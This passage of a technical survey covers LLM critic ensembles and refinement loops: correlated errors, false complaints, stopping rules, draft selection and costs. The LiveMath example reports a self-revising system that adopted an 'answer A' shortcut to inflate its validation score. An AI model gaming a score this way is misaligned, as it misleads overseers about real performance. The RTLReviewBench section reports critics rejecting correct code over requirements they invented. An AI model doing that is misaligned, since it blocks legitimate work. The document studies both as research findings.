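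In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) attributes most shared failure to hard questions. Across 27,842 items, the median chance-corrected agreement between models was 0.498. Adjusting for each item's difficulty left a median correlation of −0.018. Kohli, by contrast, found that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI.

The two studies probably disagree because they define difficulty differently. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed about an item, while Zinner inferred it statistically from the models' own results. A question that people find easy but most models get wrong counts as a shared error for Kohli and as a hard question for Zinner. An ensemble is likely to get it wrong however it is classified. Zinner also found that which models failed together had almost no relation to which company made them.

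A critic with a very different design may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. The expected rate would be 50.3% if the errors were independent. Stronger models from the same developers repeated the errors too. Mistakes in the human labels could account for some of this agreement.

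### Why a panel of small judges beat GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the case against panels. In this study, three small models from different developers checked answers against a reference answer. The panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. The table gives the results as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

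| Agreement with people (κ) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge. They mainly compared it with GPT-4, but the table supports a similar explanation. GPT-4 was a poor judge on this task, and the small models individually beat it in eight of nine comparisons. The panel scored 0.014 higher than its best member on Natural Questions and 0.004 higher on TriviaQA, but 0.006 lower on HotpotQA. Much of GPT-4's weakness came from its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

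The panel still had advantages. The best member varied between datasets, so using all three avoided having to choose one. When the judges ranked chatbots, the panel's ranking correlated at 0.917 with a public leaderboard based on human votes, compared with 0.883 for the best members. Verga and colleagues also found that each judge tended to score its own answers too highly, a bias that a panel dilutes.

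### Voting and fault-finding

All of these panels voted or averaged their scores, so a judge that was alone in being right was outvoted. In a feedback loop, the reviser can correct the draft even if only one critic points out that 1900 wasn't a leap year.

Suppose each critic notices a certain fault with probability q. The chance that at least one of n independent critics notices it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

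With q = 0.4, at least one of four critics catches the fault 87% of the time, while a majority of nine such critics would report it only 27% of the time. An ensemble can therefore be good at finding faults even if its majority vote usually misses them.

Shared blind spots reduce this benefit as well. Suppose each critic independently has an 80% chance of noticing any given fault in one half of all faults, but no critic ever notices those in the other half. Each critic still catches 40% of faults overall, but four together catch just under 50%, and even a hundred could not exceed 50%.

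Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much two models' reviews overlapped on the 150 planted errors from the earlier *Cross-Context Review* study. The errors were in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and talks written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude in a fresh session found 56 errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64, and both found 35 of the same errors. Together they found 85, or 56.7%. If the two reviews had been independent, they would have found about 96.

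Song's results can't separate the benefit of a different critic from that of a better one. Of 145 errors, two Claude reviews together found 64, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 82. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference between 76 and 82 could be due to chance.

The report *LLM Code Reviews* found less overlap. Of the 154 confirmed defects, 87 were each found by only one model, and no model found more than about 64% of the total. Adding a model from a second developer gave the largest gain. If the list of confirmed defects came from the models' own reports, though, it would leave out any defect they all missed and so overstate coverage.

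### What eight reviewers missed

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used human reviews to look for faults that a whole panel misses. It collected 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Up to eight models from different developers reviewed each paper, and the study compared the results with the original human reviews and decisions.

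Each model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Their combined reviews missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), complaints about weak comparisons with rival methods were especially common in reviews by three language models, while human reviewers were more likely to complain that a paper hadn't properly analysed its computing costs.

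Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that the models gave more similar ratings after reading each other's reviews, but these ratings were no closer to the human ones. In a separate test, nine models acted as the chair who makes the final decision. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given the human reviews. Part of this difference is expected, since the conferences had based their decisions on those human reviews.

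Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses and instructions not to conform. None both made the reviewers' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores.

The study treats human reviews as the standard, and its main measure of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for valid points that only they raised. Missing many human criticisms doesn't make a review worse overall. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than those by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. A panel can write excellent reviews and still have blind spots, and the faults it misses stay in the draft however many rounds the same critics complete.

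### False complaints add up too

The formula for the chance that at least one critic finds a real fault also applies to false complaints. If each critic independently has a 10% chance of raising a false complaint about a correct draft, at least one of four critics will do so 34% of the time, and at least one of nine will 61% of the time.

Whether more critics help depends on how these two effects balance. Suppose 80% of drafts are correct and each critic catches a real fault 40% of the time. Suppose also that the reviser obeys every complaint, so that a correct one repairs the draft and a false one spoils it. The share of correct answers after one round is then:

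| Independent critics | Real fault caught | Correct answers, 2% false complaints | Correct answers, 10% false complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 40% | 86.4% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 64% | 89.6% | 77.6% |
| 4 | 87% | 91.2% | 69.9% |
| 9 | 99% | 86.5% | 50.8% |

Accuracy peaks at four critics and then falls when the critics are careful. If they are careless, the first critic doesn't improve accuracy and each later one lowers it. Real revisers ignore some bad advice, so adding critics is safer in practice than these results imply, but they also ignore some good advice.

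Current models often criticize good work. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 75.6% recommended major revision or rejection. The rate ranged from 17.5% for the most lenient model to 100% for the harshest, whose recommendations therefore could not help identify the good papers. Some of the criticism was valid, since published articles do contain real faults. But when each article contained one planted flaw, the models caught it only 17.0% to 60.5% of the time.

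Other complaints are too general to be useful. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted stock phrases in reviews of machine-learning papers, such as requests for more detailed analysis or newer comparisons. Each phrase appeared in 9 to 37 of Llama's 50 reviews, but in no more than 8 of GPT's. Such comments take up the reviser's attention but help little. In the writing test by Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, a stock critique was about as useful as no critique.

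Critics from another developer can make false complaints of their own. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other developers produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. In 136 of these, the reviewer apparently claimed that a tool or feature didn't exist, probably because it was missing from the reviewer's training data.

### Choosing the critics

Using critics from a second developer is easy, and the evidence for it is moderately good. Both Song's experiment and *LLM Code Reviews* found that it caught more faults. But the benefit doesn't keep growing with each added developer. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number of judges was 1.93, slightly below the 2.1 that the formula gives for seven judges with average correlation. In the full panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers. The highest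 correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A critic also has to be capable enough. In Song's test, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash, though from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The best critic may also depend on the material. Claude scored higher than the other models on code but lower than all of them on tutorials. Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

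A voting panel can benefit from including a weaker judge whose votes differ more from the others'. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The judges they removed ranked 1st to 6th in accuracy, and the replacements ranked 15th to 32nd. The panel's accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong judges had mostly repeated each other's votes. They chose the swaps using the correct answers, so the method requires labelled examples.

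There is less evidence that giving one model several roles helps. Kohli found that rewording the prompt didn't reduce the correlation, and different personalities usually lowered accuracy in the MARS experiments. Giving critics different tasks, such as checking the arithmetic or the sources, seems more promising than giving them different personalities, but none of these studies tested it.

The best-supported way to make a critic different is to give it information that the generator didn't have. In experiments by Gou and colleagues, for example, web search results made criticism more useful. Varying only how models receive their evidence may not be enough. Zinner predicted that doing so would reduce shared failures more than switching to another model would, but two tests contradicted the prediction.

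Critics should also write their reports before reading anyone else's, because discussion made the reviewers in Wei and colleagues' study more alike without making them more accurate.

Developers can measure how much each critic adds by running every candidate separately on drafts from their own material. Some drafts should have known faults, and others should be correct to expose false complaints. Developers can then keep the best critic and add the one that catches the most faults the first missed, as long as it doesn't raise too many false complaints. In Kohli's data, about 200 items were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number.

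## When should the loop stop?

Many loops simply return whatever draft exists when they end, but when to stop and which draft to return are separate decisions. Six stopping rules are common:

| Rule | The loop ends when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | it has run a set number of rounds | easy and hard questions get the same number |
| Approval | the critics find nothing to correct | critics can be too strict or too lenient |
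| Score threshold | a draft's score reaches a set level | with enough tries, a bad draft can pass by luck |
| Unchanged answer | a revision gives the same answer again | a wrong answer can be stable |
| Small change in meaning | successive drafts mean nearly the same thing | a wrong draft can be stable too |
| Expected gain | another round would probably cost more than it adds | it needs a reliable score and data from past runs |

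Most systems combine several rules. *3DCodeVerse* (2026), which writes code for 3D scenes, stops when it has resolved every listed problem, when a round leaves the code unchanged, or after four rounds or 60 minutes. *Cycle-of-Thought* (2026), which answers questions about tables in document images, stops when its critic reports that no changes are needed and rates its own confidence at least 4 out of 5, or after three rounds. N-Critics also capped the number of rounds, at four for toxicity and three for facts. Of the six rules, only a cap guarantees that the loop ends, so the others need one as a backup.

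### How many critics should have to approve?

If all four critics have to approve a draft, and each has an independent 10% chance of raising a false complaint, the loop sends a good draft back 34% of the time.

Requiring fewer approvals fixes this but lets more bad drafts through. The table assumes that each critic detects the fault in a bad draft 40% of the time.

| Approvals needed, out of four | Good draft sent back | Bad draft accepted |
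|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 13% |
| 3 | 5% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 82% |

None of these settings works well, because the critics miss too many faults. If each critic caught a fault 80% of the time, a rule requiring three approvals would accept only 3% of bad drafts and still send back 5% of good ones.

Repeated rounds make false approval more likely because the loop stops at the first approval. If a bad draft has a 13% chance of passing each review and the revisions never fix it, the chance that it passes at least one of four reviews is 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) collect moderate evidence over several rounds instead of releasing an answer after one good score. Their method limits the chance of releasing an answer to a task that the generator and verifier can't reliably solve.

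Real false-alarm rates vary widely. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 correct and 114 buggy pieces of Verilog, a hardware description language. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct code rejected ranged from 2% to 59% across all 12. Four of the better reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, rejected 11% to 16%. If their errors were independent, a rule requiring all four to approve would send back 45% of correct code. Because models tend to make the same mistakes, the real figure is probably between 16%, the highest of the four rates, and 45%.

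Many false rejections came from requirements that the reviewer invented, such as a particular way to reset the circuit. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary software, where reviewers rejected correct programs for being slow or hard to read, although nobody had asked for speed or readability.

Asking the same critic again seldom helps. When Mahmud sampled five verdicts per item from each of three models, 93% to 94% of the items got the same verdict all five times. A critic that wrongly rejects a good draft will therefore probably reject it again in the next round, and the loop will continue to its round limit unless the reviser changes the draft to meet a requirement the critic made up.

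Asking the critic for its reason before its verdict helps. The benchmark's default format put the verdict first, and Google's Gemma 4 approved one module and then explained that it was buggy. Reversing the order raised accuracy by an average of 8 points for three weaker models. GPT-4.1 went from 70% to 86% when it was also told to trace the logic step by step. A loop that stops on approval should therefore ask each critic for its criticism before its verdict.

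### Critics that approve at once and critics that never do

In *ATLAS*, Qin, Cao and Xie (2026) ran Self-Refine with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and let the critic end the loop. The critic accepted the first draft on most questions. On three of the four benchmarks, the loop averaged 1.05 to 1.68 drafts per question, out of a maximum of eight.

They also tested a version with a sceptical critic, which was prompted to set the draft's reasoning aside, form a fresh view of the question, and then look for the weakest step, hidden assumptions and unused information. The critic also had to reject every draft until the loop had produced at least three.

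| Correct (%) | HLE-Verified | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 48.0 | 77.1 | 83.3 | 19.6 |
| Loop ends when the critic approves | 53.0 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 21.4 |
| Sceptical critic, at least three drafts | 58.0 | 82.3 | 85.4 | 21.1 |

The sceptical version did slightly better than the version that could stop at once on HLE-Verified (expert-level questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and BabyVision (visual puzzles). Over all 861 questions, it gave 12 more correct answers. Qin and colleagues changed the critic's instructions and the minimum number of drafts together, so either could explain the gain.

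Other models are much harsher on their own work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and gave the same solutions to three reviewers. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once.

| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
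| None | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52% |

Gemini found the most errors but also rejected about a third of its own correct solutions. Those 18 false rejections did little damage because Gemini changed its answer in only three cases, though all three new answers were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, approved nearly everything. A loop with Llama as its critic would almost always stop at the first draft.

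The result for gpt-oss-20b looks best, though the gap between 58% and 64% could be due to chance. Its count of only one false rejection also makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the experiment counted unreadable reviews as approvals and 16% of this model's reviews were unreadable.

Some critics never approve a draft. In one experiment in Shrivastava (2026), *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, the critic was a small Llama model that could end the loop by approving a draft, but the loop ran to its cap of six drafts on all 80 questions.

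Whether a loop ends can depend more on the model than on the task. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts (standing instructions) and declare when they were finished. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in all 18 of their runs, but GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. The task had no correct answer, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary questions. Still, replacing the critic with another model will probably change the number of rounds, even if the prompts stay the same.

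*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), a system for research mathematics, has a stricter approval rule. It uses GPT-5.5 Pro as both author and critic. The critic normally keeps a memory of earlier rounds. When it accepts a proof, a fresh copy without that memory must accept it too, and the author must have marked the proof as ready. Otherwise the loop continues until it reaches a limit on rounds, money or time.

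The second check mattered on one of the ten problems in a public challenge. The critic with memory accepted versions of the proof seven times, and the fresh critic rejected every one. Human referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. But the system also accepted a proof that relied on an unsupported claim. On another problem, the critic wrongly rejected every version, although the referees judged the result correct apart from minor revisions. If the system had returned only approved proofs, the user would never have received that one.

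### When the draft stops changing

A loop can also stop when the answer stops changing, without anyone's approval. For a short answer such as "Wonderbra", a program can check whether the revision repeats it. Long texts rarely repeat word for word, so a program has to measure how much their meaning changed.

Shrivastava does this with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A small model converts each draft into 384 numbers, which define a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings get similar directions. If eₜ is the embedding of draft t, the distance between two successive drafts is

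dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

The cosine is 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction, so the distance is 0. The loop stops when the distance stays below a threshold ε for k drafts in a row. This requirement, called a patience window, prevents one small edit from ending the loop before a larger edit can follow. In the experiments, ε was 0.06 and k was 2.

One question was "Are both cypress and ajuga genera?" The reference answer is no. The loop produced these drafts:

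| Draft | Words | Distance from previous draft | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The third draft was the first with a distance below 0.06. The fourth was the second in a row, so the loop stopped there instead of going on to six. By then, the answer to a yes-or-no question had grown from 16 words to 162. The rule returned the fourth draft, although the third had scored slightly higher.

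The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and combines a judging model's ratings of how well the draft follows the supplied passages, how relevant the draft is to the question, and how suitable the passages are.

#### The 60-question test

Shrivastava tuned ε and k on 20 questions from HotpotQA and tested the rules on 60 others. The loop wrote six drafts for each question, and every stopping rule chose from those same drafts, so no rule could benefit from a luckier set. The table compares each rule with always writing six drafts, which used about 11,000 tokens per question and scored 0.670.

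| Rule | Average drafts | Change in tokens | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change in meaning | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Always three drafts | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| All signals, with a judge after every draft | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best draft, chosen with hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Stopping once the meaning of the drafts settled, as measured by embeddings, saved 38% of the tokens and barely changed the average score. But a fixed cap of three drafts saved more tokens and scored about the same, so this test gives no reason to prefer the embedding rule to a lower cap. The first draft alone scored at least as well as six drafts and used a seventh of the tokens.

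The rule that used all the signals could also stop the loop when the judge's score failed to rise. With this rule, the loop wrote fewer than half as many drafts as the six-draft loop but used more than twice as many tokens, because the judge had to read each draft. A stopping rule that calls extra models has to save more tokens than those calls use.

The last row shows an oracle, which picks the highest-scoring draft after all the drafts have been scored. Its gain of 0.115 suggests that some drafts were much better than the ones the practical rules returned, but part of this gain is probably noise in the judge's scores. Suppose all six drafts were equally good and the judge's scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.09. The highest of the six scores would be about 0.115 above the average, so noise of that size could explain the whole gain. Shrivastava acknowledges that the judge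 is noisy but doesn't measure how much its scores vary when it scores the same draft again.

The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model was writer, critic and judge, so the test is weak evidence about loops with stronger models or several critics. HotpotQA answers are also short, so revision has little to improve. The embedding rule and the six-draft loop had similar scores, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of 0.02.

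Small changes between drafts don't prove that the answer is good. A draft that says 1900 was a leap year and one that says it wasn't can have similar embeddings, because nearly all the words are the same. The rule could then end the loop just as the reviser corrects the error, or before a later round can correct it. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) also recommends stopping after several small changes, but texts can stabilize whether or not they are correct.

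### When another round costs more than it adds

In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) describe a loop that replaces its current draft only when a new one scores higher. It stops when the expected improvement from another round is worth no more than the cost of that round.

Let x be the score of the best draft so far, from 0 to 1. Let β be the value in dollars of raising the score from 0 to 1, and c the cost of a round. After another round, the best score is

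x′ = max(x, score of the new draft)

which can't be lower than x. Suppose the loop can run for at most m rounds. Let Vₖ(x) be the expected value, from that point on, of having a best score of x after k rounds and making the best decisions from then on. At the cap, the loop has to stop, so

Vₘ(x) = βx

Before the cap, it can stop or continue:

Vₖ(x) = max{βx, −c + E[Vₖ₊₁(x′)]}

This is called a Bellman equation. The first term in the braces is the value of stopping now. The second is the value of running another round and then making the best decision with the new score, minus the cost of the round. E stands for the average over the scores that the round might produce.

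The solution starts from the end. When only one round remains, continuing is worth −c + βE[x′], so the loop should stop if

β · E[x′ − x] ≤ c

Hammar and colleagues assume that the expected gain, E[x′ − x], never rises as x rises, because a better draft leaves less to improve. If so, the loop should continue until x reaches some threshold α.

The same threshold applies in every earlier round, however many rounds remain. If the best score x is already at least α, it can't fall, so the loop would stop after one more round. That round's expected gain is no more than its cost, so there is no reason to continue. If x is below α, one more round is worth its cost even without the option of further rounds, and that option can only add to the value of continuing.

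This argument fails if the loop always replaces the old draft with the new one. The score could then fall below α after a bad revision, and running more rounds to raise it again might be worthwhile.

#### An example in dollars

Suppose each round costs $0.01 and raising an answer's score from 0 to 1 is worth $0.20. The loop should stop when the expected gain from another round is 0.05 or less, since a gain of 0.05 is worth $0.01.

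To find the threshold, the developer needs to know how much a round usually adds at each score. Suppose a round has a 25% chance of improving the draft, and an improvement closes half of the gap between the current score, x, and 1. The expected gain is 0.25 × 0.5 × (1 − x), or 0.125(1 − x). This equals 0.05 when x is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6.

A draft with a score of 0.4 has an expected gain of 0.075, worth 1.5 cents. Another round costs 1 cent, so the loop continues. If the round succeeds, the score rises to 0.7 and the next expected gain falls to 0.0375, worth 0.75 cents, so the loop stops. If the round fails, the loop keeps the old draft and runs another round, up to the cap.

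The threshold depends on how much the answer matters. If a full score is worth $1, the loop should continue until the draft scores 0.92. If it is worth only $0.05, another round isn't worthwhile even for a draft that scores 0.

Extra critics raise the cost of each round. Suppose the $0.01 covered one critic call and one reviser call at the same price. With four critics, a round takes five calls and costs $0.025. If a full score is worth $0.20, no round would then be worth more than it costs unless the added critics made improvements larger or more likely.

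#### Results on code

Hammar and colleagues tested the rule on EffiBench, a benchmark of programming tasks. A program that fails its tests scores 0, and one that passes gets a higher score for using less time and memory. They ran three models for ten rounds on 50 tasks to estimate the usual gain at each score, then used the resulting thresholds on 50 other tasks. A round cost about $0.01 with Claude Haiku 4.5, $0.005 with GPT Codex Mini 5.1 and $0.0025 with Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1.

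Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the total cost kept rising steadily. The researchers tried four values of β for each model. In all 12 combinations, their threshold gave a higher average value after subtracting costs than fixed limits of one to six rounds or an earlier rule that adjusts its threshold as it runs. No single fixed limit suited every case, because the best limit was higher when quality was worth more.

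These results are good evidence for the rule on tasks like the ones used to set it. On other kinds of tasks, a developer would have to estimate the gains again. The rule also ignores how a draft reached its current score, so a draft that scores 0.3 after one round gets the same prediction as one that scores 0.3 after eight failed rounds, though the second task is probably harder. On questions like those in the *Feedback Friction* experiments, where progress soon slowed, the rule might keep the loop running for rounds that are unlikely to succeed.

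The larger problem for an ensemble of critics is that its scores may be unreliable. EffiBench runs each program and measures the result, but critics can only give an opinion of an essay. If their scores are noisy, the loop will sometimes keep a worse draft because it scored higher by chance, and the recorded best score will rise even when quality doesn't. Averaging several critics' scores reduces the noise, but this helps less when their errors are correlated. This rule also requires numerical scores, so it doesn't work with critics that write only comments or verdicts.

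### Which draft should the user get?

An earlier draft can be better than the last one. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a model revised advice for rice growers ten times. Crop scientists' average rating rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 after three rounds, then fell to 2.64 after ten, which was worse than not revising at all. Language models that judged the same texts also preferred an earlier version, from round 4, but they still rated the last version above the first. If these models had been used to check that the final draft was better than the first, they would have approved a text that the scientists considered worse.

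Keeping the best draft so far also affects later revisions, because the reviser always starts from it. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) uses this approach for computer-checked proofs. A model revises the current best proof using the checker's error messages, and the new version replaces the old one only if it looks more promising in a comparison. Without this comparison, mistakes from bad revisions could accumulate over many rounds.

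#### Stopping late and returning an early version

*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) separates the decision to stop from the choice of what to return. It studies systems that repeatedly rewrite a standing prompt or set of instructions. In each round, the system tests the current version and a proposed replacement on the same validation tasks, and adopts the replacement if it solves more of them.

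One disappointing round doesn't show that progress has ended, so the method collects evidence over several. For each task, X is 1 if only the new version solves it, −1 if only the current version does, and 0 if there is no difference. The method multiplies together the factors

1 + λ(ε − X)

where ε is the smallest average gain worth having and λ controls how strongly each result counts. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.4, a task with no difference multiplies the evidence by 1.004, a newly solved task by 0.604 and a newly failed one by 1.404. If 200 tasks show no differences at all, the evidence grows by a factor of 2.2 in each round. The main experiments stopped the loop when the evidence reached 20, which in this example would take four rounds.

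The method starts a new product in every round so that large early gains don't hide a later stall. When the loop stops, the round in which the largest product started is the best estimate of when useful improvement ended. The user gets the version from just before that round.

Yin and colleagues tested this on SkillOpt, a system that rewrites a document of instructions, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model. They measured accuracy on questions the system hadn't used during its revisions.

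| | SearchQA | GSM8K | OfficeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after | round 4 of 40 | round 4 of 40 | round 8 of 16 |
| Returned version from | round 1 | round 1 | round 4 |
| Tokens saved | 91.6% | 89.8% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of returned version | 82.4% | 97.4% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy after the full run | 82.0% | 98.2% | 33.7% |

The differences in accuracy are small, though the OfficeQA test had only 172 questions, too few to rule out a loss of almost nine points. On a fourth benchmark, SpreadsheetBench, the system kept improving until round 11, and the method correctly let it continue to the end of its 16 rounds.

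A fifth benchmark, LiveMath, shows how choosing the highest score can go wrong. In round 16, the system adopted an instruction to answer "A" without any reasoning. Its validation score rose sharply because "A" was the correct answer unusually often, so a rule that kept the best-scoring version would have chosen this one. Yin and colleagues' method stopped at round 8 and returned the version from round 1. But the method can't detect such shortcuts. It avoided this one only because the real improvement ended long before the shortcut appeared, and it might have returned the shortcut if the system had found it in round 2.

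This method needs tasks with known answers. That requirement suits a prompt that a company will use thousands of times, but someone who wants one good essay has only a few drafts and the critics' opinions of them.

Using an imperfect score to choose between drafts may be no better than taking the last one. *MatLoom* (2026), a system that creates digital materials from text descriptions, compared its selected version with the last revision in 423 runs. On one automatic measure of how well the result matched the description, the selected version scored higher in 42% of runs, lower in 32% and the same in the rest. But a judging model scored the selected versions about one point lower on average than the last revisions.

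A loop can at least avoid changing drafts for no reason. *3DCodeVerse* ranks its versions by score and breaks ties in favour of the one with fewer detected errors, then the earlier one. For an essay, a critic that hasn't seen the earlier discussion, as in ProofCouncil, could make the final choice. It could compare the drafts in both orders to check that its preference doesn't depend on which draft is shown first. It would keep the earlier draft unless the later one won both times.

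## What does the loop cost, and would more samples be a better use of the money?

With n = 4 critics and T = 4 full rounds, the loop makes 21 model calls. The critics in a round can run in parallel, but the reviser needs their feedback, and the next round needs the revised answer. The loop therefore takes at least 1 + 2T sequential steps, or nine here. A model can write any number of independent drafts in parallel, in a single step.

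### The bill for four critics and four rounds

Providers usually charge one price for input, the tokens a model reads, and a higher price for output, the tokens it writes. Let p be the length of the user's request, d the length of a draft and c the length of a critique. Leaving out the short instructions to each model,

output = (1 + T)d + nTc

input = p + T[(n + 1)(p + d) + nc]

The generator's input is only the request. In each round, the n critics and the reviser each receive the request and the draft, and the reviser also receives the n critiques.

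With a 500-token request, 800-token drafts and 200-token critiques, the loop generates 7,200 tokens across 5 drafts and 16 critiques. It reads 29,700 tokens, and the critics account for 20,800 of them. Nine independent drafts would also generate 7,200 tokens but would read only 4,500.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Peak prices for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper model, are $0.30 and $1.20. The table applies these prices to the example.

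| | Output tokens | Input tokens | Cost with Opus | Cost with Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 800 | 500 | 1.8¢ | 0.1¢ |
| Nine independent drafts | 7,200 | 4,500 | 16.2¢ | 1.0¢ |
| Loop | 7,200 | 29,700 | 26.3¢ | 1.8¢ |
| Loop in which every call reads the full history | 7,200 | 77,700 | 45.5¢ | 3.2¢ |

Running the loop on Opus costs as much as 14 or 15 separate Opus drafts. On Flash, the loop costs about the same as one Opus draft.

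Many current models reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning counts as output. In tests by Yang, Li and colleagues, one answer to a hard mathematics problem cost 5.1 cents with Flash, which pays for about 40,000 output tokens at these prices. For such models, the cost depends more on the number of calls than on the amount of rereading.

The last row of the table follows the design of Self-Refine, which keeps earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt. If every critic and reviser reads all of it, the extra input is

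(n + 1)(d + nc) × T(T − 1)/2

In the example, this adds 48,000 tokens over four rounds. The added tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of rounds, so eight rounds would add 224,000. Showing the history only to the reviser would add 9,600 tokens over four rounds.

### Ways to cut the bill

A loop can shorten the history instead of dropping it. In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) describe CoRefine, which cuts each earlier attempt by 90% to 95%, keeping the final answer and the main steps. A 90% cut would reduce the extra 48,000 tokens to 4,800. However, a summary can lose the detail that explains why an attempt failed.

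Caching makes rereading cheaper. The provider stores the model's processed version of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt starts the same way. Suppose stored tokens cost a tenth of the usual price and one model fills every role. Only 6,900 of the 29,700 input tokens are new, and the loop on Opus costs 18.1 cents instead of 26.3. With the full history, the cost falls from 45.5 cents to 20.0.

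These are best-case figures. Using different models as critics helps them catch more faults, but it would save much less because one model can't use another's cache. Four different critics would each have to process every new draft.

Using cheaper critics is a simpler way to save money. In the example, the loop costs 26.3 cents on Opus, and the four critics account for 14.7 cents of that. Switching the critics to Flash would cut their cost to 1.0 cent and the total to 12.6 cents. Small critics did nearly as well as large ones in the experiments with Qwen3 and Gemma 3, although a critic that lacks the relevant facts can't correct a factual error.

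Running the loop only on inputs that need it can also save money. If 60% of first drafts go straight to the user, the average cost on Opus falls from 26.3 cents to 11.6 cents, plus the cost of deciding which drafts need the loop. CoRefine similarly varies the number of attempts, usually stopping after one or two on easy problems and making five or more on difficult ones.

A filter saves little if it rarely avoids further model calls. Yang, Li and colleagues tried a filter for choosing among three programs. It called a judging model only when the leading programs tied on the example tests, but ties were so common that it called the judge for 465 of 498 sets of programs. A filter can also accept a wrong draft that the loop might have repaired.

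### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose one answer is right 70% of the time and the loop raises this to 75%. That gain doesn't show that the critiques were worth buying, because a majority vote over 14 answers might have reached 78% for the same money. An equal-compute comparison measures

advantage = accuracy of the loop − accuracy of a vote with the same budget

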